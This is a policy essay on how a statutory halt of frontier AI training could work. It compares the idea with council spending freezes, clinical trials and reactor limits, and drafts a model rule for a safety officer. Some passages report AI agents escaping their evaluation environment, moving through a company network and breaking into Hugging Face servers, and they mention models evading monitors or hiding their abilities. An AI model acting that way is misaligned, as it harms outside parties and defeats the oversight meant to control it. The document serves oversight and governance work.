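Some results are too close to a threshold to judge with confidence, such as METR's figure of 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of 2 for faster AI progress. A trial statistician would want to know the margin of error before deciding whether the threshold had been reached.

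Tests can also be too slow to be useful. The reactor lid at Davis-Besse could corrode faster than the inspection schedule allowed for, and Anthropic's laboratory trials were too slow to keep up with its models. A test at a checkpoint can trigger a useful halt only if the result arrives before the model has advanced far beyond the tested version.

#### Repeated tests on a changing model

A developer that runs many tests at many checkpoints will get some false alarms, which are far more disruptive when they stop a training run than when they delay a bank payment. But the developer can't simply adopt the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, because a model changes between checkpoints, so each test examines something slightly different, whereas a drug stays the same as evidence about it builds up. The boundaries also require the strongest evidence at the start, which would lead staff to discount early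 warnings in a training run, when a halt could prevent the most harm.

Repeated testing can also clear a model that should fail. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If staff can run the test up to five times and keep the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the runs are independent. The lesson from clinical trials is to set the number of attempts, the testing method and the halting score before anyone sees a result. Magic's rule about LiveCodeBench fixed the test and the score, unlike broader promises to keep risk "acceptable".

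#### Who has to prove what

The NRC waited for proof that Davis-Besse was leaking, when it could have made FirstEnergy prove that the reactor was sound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes a similar burden of proof for AI developers, who would have to make a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Reviewers would presume the system unsafe unless the argument convinced them. Anthropic's old policy partly worked this way, since the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

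A safety case can also have an expiry condition. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the developer must write a new one once further training has used more than 10% of the computing power used in pretraining, or once better tools and prompts have improved the model by more than a year's expected progress. That would give a long training run something like a reactor's inspection schedule. The example also treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people reaches 1 in 10 million a year. No current test could establish a number that small, and such an estimate can be far wrong when it leaves out the process causing the damage, as the NRC's calculation for Davis-Besse did. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an adequate case for much more dangerous systems.

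#### Who sees the results

Trial sponsors agree not to see the comparison between the groups. AI developers could hardly do the same, because their engineers need the test results to improve the model and its safeguards. But developers could send the raw results to an outside group at the same time as to their own executives. The six METR staff inside Anthropic have some of this access, and they have no stake in whether a particular run continues. They lack a protocol that commits Anthropic in advance to stop at a given result, or an ethics committee that would demand an explanation if the company ignored their advice.

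## How stopping computation differs from stopping spending

The spending freeze that an English council's finance officer can trigger is the clearest precedent for a halt that one employee can start, but Parliament designed it for money. An employee who wanted to stop a training run in the same way would find the danger harder to measure, and their colleagues would have less to gain from stopping. The halted model would also still exist, and competitors could carry on.

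### Comparing sums and comparing risks

A finance officer compares what a council expects to spend with what it has, both in pounds. If the council expects to spend £104 million and has £100 million, it is £4 million short, and an auditor can check both figures. The forecast may rest on bad assumptions, as Woking's did, but the accounts eventually show what the council spent.

An AI developer has to compare a probability of harm with a limit, and its accounts contain neither. Suppose the safety staff put the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe at 1%, the product staff put it at 0.1%, and the company's limit is 0.5%. Releasing the model without a catastrophe wouldn't show who was right, because a model with a 1% risk causes none 99 times out of 100. The company would have to release about 300 such models to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. An officer can therefore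 rarely prove afterwards that a halt was necessary, and executives who refuse to halt can usually point to a good result.

The limit is a matter of choice too. A council's resources set its limit, but a developer or a legislature has to decide how much risk other people should bear. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. (An S-1 is the form on which a company registers shares for sale to the American public.)

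In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that before a large training run, developers disclose its dates, its computing power, the capability they expect and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. Computing power, data and capability tend to rise together in fairly predictable ways, so an official could check whether the figures are consistent. The disclosure would be something like a budget for the run, but it would forecast what the model will be able to do, not how likely it is to do harm. Belfield also warns that training can produce surprises.

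### Who bears the loss

A spending freeze mainly protects a council, and the residents who fund it, from the council's own losses. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face. A safety officer at an AI developer therefore has to ask colleagues to accept a definite loss to protect people they will mostly never meet.

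Lawsuits can shift some of the loss back to the company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors it could face suits over harm its models cause. But a company can't pay out more than it has, and victims may struggle to prove which model was responsible.

One developer's accident can also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Each company therefore has a reason to want its competitors to be careful, but this does not compensate it for what it loses by halting its own work.

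Financial markets give little warning of the worst outcomes. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility.

### What a halt can undo

A council that freezes spending still has the money to use later, but a company that halts a training run can't save the idle processor hours, so the halt usually wastes money. Little else is lost, since engineers can resume the run from the last checkpoint.

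A release is harder to reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access and restore it later, as Anthropic did with two models in June and July 2026. But an attacker who has already used the model to find a software flaw still knows about it. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall them. In August, open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

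A company that delays publishing the weights can still publish them next month, but it can't take them back once they are out. This is a good reason to require less evidence of danger for delaying publication than for interrupting a service that the company can switch off at any time.

When a council declines to sign a contract, it leaves nothing dangerous behind, but a halted training run leaves a partly trained model that someone can steal. Anthropic's prospectus lists hackers working for states and insiders, including people who might take a job there under a false identity, among the threats to its data and models. The company's own staff can also use a halted model to help build its successor unless the halt forbids it. An order that only switches off the processors prevents neither. The order would also have to cover every saved copy, and OpenAI's staff at first missed one in July.

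### What a two-week halt costs

Suppose a developer stops a run on 100,000 processors for 14 days. At $2.50 an hour for each processor, the idle machines cost $6 million a day, or $84 million in total. Even the H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for slightly more than that in mid-October, at $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). At the B200 price, the halt costs $22.8 million a day, or $320 million in total.

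Suppose also that the model might cause $50 billion of harm, a figure chosen only for illustration. The halt is worth its cost if the drop in the probability of harm, multiplied by $50 billion, is more than the halt costs. The probability has to fall by about 0.17 percentage points at the old price of $2.50, and by 0.64 points with B200s, for example from 2% to 1.36%.

The table also includes two larger halts. In one, Anthropic leaves idle all the computing power it rents from SpaceXAI. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it once the full capacity is ready in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the other, SpaceXAI stops the roughly 860,000 processors it plans for its Colossus 2 site, a figure from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The calculation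 prices each processor at $10.85 an hour, the late-November price of a similar chip, the B300.

| What stands idle for 14 days | Cost | Fall in probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $92 million | 0.18 points |
| 100,000 B200s | $320 million | 0.64 points |
| All the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI | $1.43 billion | 2.9 points |
| 860,000 processors at Colossus 2 | $3.1 billion | 6.3 points |

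The result depends at least as much on the assumed harm as on the price of chips. The B200 halt would have to lower the probability of harm by 32 percentage points if the harm were $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's SB 53, but by only 0.064 points if it were $500 billion.

Whether a halt is worth its cost also depends on whose losses count. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the $50 billion loss, the B200 halt would be worth its cost to the company only if it lowered the probability of that loss by at least 6.4 percentage points. A company that counted only its own losses would refuse any halt that lowered the probability by between 0.64 and 6.4 points, even though the halt would benefit society as a whole.

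No current test could detect a fall of 0.64 points, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing what someone would have to believe to justify a halt. They would also have to believe that staff would use the time well, because if the same run resumes after two weeks with the same safeguards, the halt has probably only postponed the harm.

#### When idle processors find other work

The rental price overstates the cost of a halt if the developer can use the processors for something else. B200 rental prices rose by 120% between January and late October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which suggests that computing power is scarce and that a company could easily find work for spare processors. It might use them to serve more customers or test its safeguards. When OpenAI moved paused jobs to more secure systems in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment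 work. Halting every run leaves far fewer alternatives than halting one. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

#### What the calculation leaves out

A delay could cost almost as much in lost revenue as in idle processors. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so releasing a model late can delay sales. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.6 billion every two weeks. If a two-week delay cost it a tenth of its revenue for that period, it would lose about $260 million, compared with $320 million for the B200s.

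The company may also lose some of its lead. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a two-week halt would use up more than a tenth of that gap.

A pause also delays a model's benefits. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack delayed Astra's release by some weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The first outsiders to receive Astra's full cybersecurity abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, so these defenders waited longer for the model.

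Money is a poor measure of the worst harms. Putting a dollar figure on an accident that kills thousands of people means pricing their lives, and no sum makes sense for a disaster that humanity could not recover from.

### Computing contracts and the pressure to release

Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". A New York Times tally that also includes chips, data centres and some conditional agreements comes to as much as $807 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

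Anthropic has to book this capacity years before it knows how much customers will want. Customers mostly pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company is trying to move large customers to fixed multi-year contracts. It told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and warned that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements.

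During a long halt, the company would still owe these bills but would have no revenue from the model that was supposed to help pay them. A shortage of money leads a council finance officer to freeze spending, but it gives an AI developer's executives a reason to release a model sooner. They might interpret an ambiguous test result more generously in a bad quarter.

Anthropic shows little sign of that much strain now. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so leaving everything it rents from SpaceXAI idle for two weeks would cost about 1% of that. In November it delayed pretraining its next model despite its commitments. The pressure would be much greater if revenue growth stalled, or if a halt lasted many months because nobody knew how to make the model safe.

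### Stopping while competitors continue

A developer that stops alone bears all the losses from its halt, and competitors may gain customers and time. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Anthropic had written in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. Buntz (2026) reports this comment alongside the company's preparations to sell shares in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*.

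Competitors can also use a company's halt to promote themselves. After OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground, however. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, which included OpenAI's pause, and thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in that period. This is evidence against the idea that halting alone is always commercially disastrous, though one short halt, followed within weeks by a strong new model, can't show what would happen to a company that stopped for six months.

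Competitors' motives determine what would persuade them to stop together. If each would gladly stop once it was sure the others had, they mainly need a way to check on each other. But if each would rather carry on while the others waited, somebody also has to penalise those who break the agreement. Public statements can't settle which is true, because a company that intended to carry on would still have reason to sound willing to stop.

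### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for stopping together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a set of tests, its developer would pause certain research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would then analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

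A danger in one company's model is a reason to involve other companies, because it is likely to appear soon in their similar models. A council's overspending usually gives its neighbours no reason to stop spending.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause in stated circumstances. They could hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or a law could require them to run the tests and to pause if a model failed. The voluntary version is the easiest both to start and to abandon. All four depend on tests that can identify a dangerous model. A false alarm would cost far more than if one company paused alone, because it would stop several companies at once.

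Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as a major obstacle. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and this could include an agreement to delay better products. Citing safety does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members from discussing fees before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable.

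Belfield argues that publishing sensitive information or giving it to a government should not raise competition concerns, unlike passing it privately to selected competitors. Developers who need to compare security measures can limit what they share or go through a third party. An auditor who told each company only that it had to stop would reveal much less than a meeting of chief executives would, though the agreement to obey the auditor could still be challenged in court.

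### The suit over the September statements

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

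Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September. Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each said the same day that they agreed with him. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as evidence that discussions began earlier.

The plaintiffs argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the engineers' case. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By their account, a developer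 can still give an officer the power to stop its own training runs.

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement and show that it harmed subscribers. Proving an agreement is harder than showing that four executives praised the same idea. All four companies could point to public statements that set no dates or limits, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released more powerful models since September. Anthropic's November delay might help the plaintiffs if they could tie it to a joint plan, but not if the company decided on it alone.

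Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked for a narrow government waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so the companies still have no waiver.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which would move its customers' claims out of court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies. That ruling keeps the four companies in one case but does not decide whether they made an illegal agreement.

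Even if the companies win, an agreement among them would leave out Meta and every Chinese developer. The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had written in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Chinese developers are unlikely to join a halt that its leading advocate presents partly as a way to stay ahead of them.

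## What the cases share and how a statutory halt could be built

Competing developers can't easily agree to stop together, so a legislature would probably have to impose any halt that bound them all. Finance, medicine and nuclear power already have most of the mechanisms such a halt would need. The table answers the seven questions about a halt for each case, including two bills that Congress has not passed.

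| Case | Who decides | Trigger | What stops | How long | Who can override | What allows a restart | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Model not shown to be below a threshold, safeguards not ready | Release and further training | Until safeguards are ready | No rule for a disagreement | The same two people accept the safeguards | None stated |
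| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The company | Its own judgement | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | The company | The company is satisfied | None |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Chief executive or delegate | A Critical capability | Further development | Until safeguards suffice | The board | Leadership accepts the safeguards | None stated |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Staff on call | A serious alert they can't show to be false | The activity concerned | Not published | Not published | Not published | None published |
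| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee | Its own judgement | Releases, perhaps training | Until it is satisfied | Nobody named | The committee accepts the fix | Court order, if an attorney general seeks one |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach, or serious concern about risk | Availability in Europe | Set case by case | EU courts | Set case by case | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
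| California's SB 53 | The company | Whatever its framework states | Whatever its framework states | As the framework states | The company, by revising the framework | As the framework states | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Nobody named | None stated | Nothing stated | – | – | – | None |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | Department of Commerce | National security | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days | Not published | Not published | Export-control penalties |
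| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release, internal use | 45 or 90 days | Hearing, then court | Conditions in the order | $10 million per violation per day; criminal if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | Running the model and access to it | No limit | The secretary or a court | None stated | $20 million a day |
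| English council | Finance officer | Likely overspend | New spending agreements | Until the council considers the report, due within 21 days | Full council | The council has considered the report | The council had no power to sign |
| Ministerial direction | Accounting officer objects | Improper or poor-value spending | That spending | Until the minister signs | The minister, in writing | The signed direction | The officer answers to Parliament |
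| Bank's nominated officer | The officer, then the National Crime Agency | Suspicion of laundering | One payment | Seven working days, plus 31 days after a refusal | The agency | Consent, or time passing | Up to five years in prison |
| Insolvent German company | Each director | Insolvency | Most payments | Until a court takes over | Nobody | Court proceedings | Repayment; up to three years in prison |
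| Bank's chief risk officer | Usually the chief executive or board | The officer's judgement | Some loans or trades, if bank rules allow | Set by the bank | Chief executive or board | Set by the bank | Set by the bank |
| Radiation safety officer | The officer | An unsafe operation | That operation | Until corrected | No procedure stated | The officer verifies the correction | Action by the regulator |
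| Reactor limits | The written limit | Limit exceeded or equipment missing | The reactor, unless a listed remedy applies | Until the plant is within limits | Only the regulator can loosen a limit | Plant back within limits; sometimes the regulator's agreement | Action by the regulator |
| Clinical trial | Committee recommends, sponsor decides | Boundary fixed in advance | One trial | Usually for good | The sponsor | Rarely arises | Questions from ethics committees and regulators |

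### Reports that stop work and reports that only inform

Only two of these reports stop anything by themselves: a council finance officer's report of a likely overspend, and a bank officer's request for consent to a payment. In both cases the people who want to go ahead have to wait for somebody else.

Most of the other reports stop work only if the recipient acts on them. Developers send incident reports to California and to the European AI Office, chief risk officers warn boards, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive. A trial committee's advice comes closest to a halt, because sponsors almost always follow it.

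People use narrow halts much more readily than broad ones. Bank officers hold up tens of thousands of payments a year, while councils' finance officers and American nuclear regulators have rarely ordered a halt. The comparison is rough, since there are far more payments than councils or reactors. But finance officers also tended to act years after the trouble began, which suggests they hesitate when a halt has large consequences.

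Restart conditions are the weakest part of most of these systems. A council only has to hold a meeting before restarting, and a bank may only have to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI judge for themselves whether they are ready to restart. The government had not published the export-control order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) discussed it, so outsiders could not read its terms.

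Several of the people who raise objections depend for their positions on the people they object to. Company leaders choose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and hospital managers employ the radiation safety officer. The chief executive of HBOS dismissed a risk manager who said he had warned the board. Councillors can dismiss the finance officer who polices their spending, but only by a vote of the full council. By contrast, OpenAI's company board can't remove members of the Safety and Security Committee.

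### A model rule for a frontier developer

This illustrative rule is not the text of any bill, and its time limits are starting points. It requires an officer whom the chief executive can't dismiss to report certain events to the board and a regulator. The report freezes specified work on one model. The board then has 14 days to accept the officer's conditions for restarting or to override them in writing.

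#### Which companies it covers

The rule applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Both tests come from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which California's revenue test does not cover. Few companies would qualify, since five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

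A fixed computing-power threshold becomes a worse test over time, because better algorithms let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly. Under the FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

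#### The officer

The board appoints one officer for a single five-year term. The officer may not run research or products, receives no shares or release bonuses, and names a deputy in advance. To remove the officer, the board must vote, give written reasons and notify the regulator 30 days ahead, and the removal can't take effect during a freeze. The company must give the officer the staff, computing power and access to models that the officer considers sufficient.

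These protections would also make a bad officer hard to remove. The ban on shares would deter some of the people who understand frontier models best. An officer with an open-ended claim on resources could also waste a lot of money, so the regulator would have to settle budget disputes.

Existing proposals would require less. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the law make developers identify the officer "primarily accountable" for carrying out their safety framework, and ARI also wants a named officer. But an officer can be accountable for a framework without having the power to stop a training run. Anthropic's own practice now goes further. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), summarizing Amodei's November essay, says the company's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful run. If the officer refused to sign, the run would presumably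 have to wait. However, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

#### The triggers

The officer must report if:

- a model gains access to a system, network or account without authorisation, or evades its monitoring, whether or not this happens during a test
- tests can't rule out a listed dangerous capability, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that the safeguards are adequate
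- somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights
- the company skips a required test, or a required monitor stops working

Employees who learn of such an event must tell the officer within 24 hours. They can prevent a report by showing that the event did not happen, but not by arguing that it was harmless.

A list like this is quick to apply if the law defines its terms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that a federal blueprint OpenAI published in June never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the models inside them. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes defining each level of risk by tasks that a model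 can be observed performing, such as all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that could do something equally difficult or dangerous would also count as reaching that level.

Because the list can't cover dangers that its drafters didn't foresee, the officer may also report any other serious danger. The freeze that follows such a report ends after 72 hours unless the board extends it.

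The regulator controls the list, because companies can write one set of rules for the law and another for themselves. thezvi reports that Anthropic, for example, wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. ARI would also bar the regulator from accepting a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This would prevent backsliding, but could also preserve a requirement that had proved needlessly strict.

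The AI Futures Project would rely less on judging individual models. Lifland writes that the group prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than a model's danger, but a cap would slow careful and careless developers alike.

#### The report and the freeze

The officer has 24 hours to send the same report to every director and the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would give its outside verifiers 72 hours to refer an imminent risk, but AI agents can do a lot of damage in three days. Some reports written within 24 hours will be wrong. The reports stay confidential at first so that they don't expose security flaws. The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act would similarly exempt companies' submissions from public records requests.

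The freeze begins when the officer sends the report. The company may not continue training the model or anything derived from it, release it, put it to new internal uses, or use it to build a successor. Other training runs and existing customer services can continue. Safety tests, security repairs and research into the cause can also continue if the officer approves each in writing and explains why it is needed.

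A freeze this narrow will miss a fault that the company's other models share. But an officer who could only stop everything would probably wait too long, as many councils' finance officers have. The company can exploit the exception for safety work, which Amodei's proposed waiting period also has, by describing a lot of ordinary development as safety research.

#### Review and override

If the board doesn't decide within 14 days, the freeze continues. According to Khan, OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default, since a developer may release its model if the government's evaluators miss their deadline, and the evaluators can't block a release even if they meet it. That protects companies from a slow agency, but it makes the safeguard depend on how many staff the agency has. Under the model rule, directors can't blame an agency for the delay because they schedule their own meeting.

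The directors may override the officer by a recorded vote. Those in favour sign a statement of reasons, which goes to the regulator 72 hours before work resumes, and the company publishes a redacted version within six months. The override prevents one mistaken employee from blocking a project worth billions of dollars, but it also means that a board determined to launch can do so just by signing the statement.

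The regulator therefore needs its own power to act in those 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would grant this power through emergency orders, and Congress would receive a copy of each one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI proposes an order that takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. American courts may treat a model's output as protected speech, so either kind of order would be more likely to survive a legal challenge with clear criteria and quick access to a judge.

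#### Restart and penalties

To restart without an override, the company must find the cause, fix it, and have somebody who doesn't work on the model check the fix. If the trigger was a dangerous capability, an outside evaluator must confirm that the safeguards are adequate. The company must set the number of test attempts beforehand. Sometimes nobody will find the cause, and the directors will then have to either abandon the model or take responsibility for continuing.

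ARI proposes a stricter default, under which the developer would halt further development or deployment while a dispute over a safeguard's adequacy is unresolved. Without a deadline for settling the dispute, the halt could last months.

The fine for breaking a freeze has to exceed the cost of obeying it. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum daily fine is less than the cost of leaving 100,000 Nvidia B200 processors idle for a day. The officer faces punishment only for knowingly concealing a trigger, because harsher penalties could produce the kind of defensive reporting seen in banks.

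#### Proposals that depend on officials

Other published proposals put the decision outside the company. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them.

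Officials have no stake in the company's revenue and can apply the same standard to every developer. But a test before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training, and officials who grant a licence before training can't anticipate everything the model will do. An officer inside the company can learn of a problem the same day. The two approaches would work better together, since the officer needs to report to a regulator, which needs those reports to know what is happening.

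### Two tests of the rule

#### An anomaly that staff think harmless

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI let a run continue in roughly these circumstances: agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had started using an unauthorised message board and moving through the company's network, but staff wanted to finish the run and thought the agents were only looking for test answers.

The model rule would have required a freeze, because its first trigger depends on what the agents accessed, not on whether anyone thought the access was dangerous. If everyone had used the full time allowed, the officer would have heard by 28 June and reported by 29 June, and the board would have had until 13 July, two days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. The rule might have applied a month earlier, since an OpenAI team had already found forbidden internet access in late May.

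But the directors could have met on 3 July and ended the freeze before the attack. The restart condition would then have mattered more than the deadline. OpenAI had not found the cause of the agents' behaviour, so the directors would have had to override the officer and explain their decision to the regulator.

The AI Kill Switch Act exempts structured testing. The model rule has no such exemption, but ordinary tests wouldn't trigger a freeze under it, because an agent that attacks a target inside its test environment is authorised to do so.

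The rule would not cover a subtler anomaly, such as an unexpectedly low score from a model that may be hiding its abilities. A halt would then depend on somebody telling the officer, and on the officer being worried enough to use the 72-hour power. The rule also would not help if the monitors missed the behaviour.

#### A capability that tests cannot rule out

Suppose instead that a week before a planned release, tests can't rule out that a model could break into well-protected systems by itself. The company believes its safeguards are sufficient, but no outsider has checked them.

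The second trigger applies, and both the release and further training stop. If an outside evaluator approves the safeguards after ten days, the model comes out a few days late. If the evaluator doesn't approve them, the directors must wait or override the halt.

OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra. It released the model 27 days after announcing the finding, which is longer than the rule's review period, so the rule might not have changed the release date. But it would have required an officer to approve in writing any continuing work on Astra, and an outside evaluator to confirm the safeguards.

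The rule would work less well if the tests stayed ambiguous for every new model, as Anthropic's biology tests did, because each model would trigger a freeze and directors might get used to signing overrides. The rule also would not have applied to Anthropic's November finding that AI progress was speeding up, which was about the company's research as a whole and not a capability of one model. A legislature could add the pace of research to the list, but would first have to decide what the company should stop.

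### Objections to a statutory officer

#### The company captures or removes the officer

A fixed term makes the officer harder to remove, but it does little if the officer sincerely agrees with the chief executive, as Woking's finance officer seems to have done. Listed triggers help somewhat because they depend on facts. Employees and outside evaluators should also be able to send those facts to the regulator if the officer stays silent. ARI's blueprint would protect whistleblowers and let their disclosures prompt an examination of the company.

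The regulator may be no more trustworthy. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. The model rule partly addresses this by dividing power. The officer can start a freeze but can't stop the board from ending it, and a regulator who wants to prolong it must defend that decision before a judge. Dividing power won't help if all three make the same mistake.

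#### Companies avoid looking for triggers

If finding a dangerous capability stops work, managers have a reason not to test for it. The rule therefore also requires a halt when a test is missing, much as a reactor's licence requires a shutdown when safety equipment is missing. Inspections would help enforce this. ARI wants government examiners to check companies' practices as well as test their models, because an inspection can reveal that nobody ran an evaluation.

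Weak tests are harder to deal with. A company can run every required test but make little effort to draw out what the model can do. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game. Gaming would be more difficult if outsiders ran some of the tests, but they would still depend on the company for access and technical help.

#### False alarms wear down the officer's authority

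Suppose a test wrongly flags a safe model 2% of the time, and a company runs it at 50 checkpoints a year. The company will average one false alarm a year, and the chance of at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). After a few expensive false alarms, directors may override the officer out of habit.

Requiring a second test to agree with the first before the report would make a false freeze less likely. If the tests' errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same safe model only 0.04% of the time, and the chance of a false freeze during the year would fall to about 2%. But requiring agreement would also catch fewer dangerous models. If each test catches 90% of them, both would flag only 81%. The errors may not be independent, however, since two similar tests can share the same flaw.

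A legislature has to choose which of these errors to risk. Repeat tests make sense for ambiguous capability scores, but not after an agent has broken out of its test environment, because a false alarm is then less likely and delay could do much more harm.

#### Work moves to another company or country

A developer might transfer a frozen model to a sister company or a contractor. To prevent this, the freeze can bind anyone who receives the weights. Both House bills already count affiliates together for determining which companies are covered. The AI Kill Switch Act would also let officials investigate abroad where other laws allow it.

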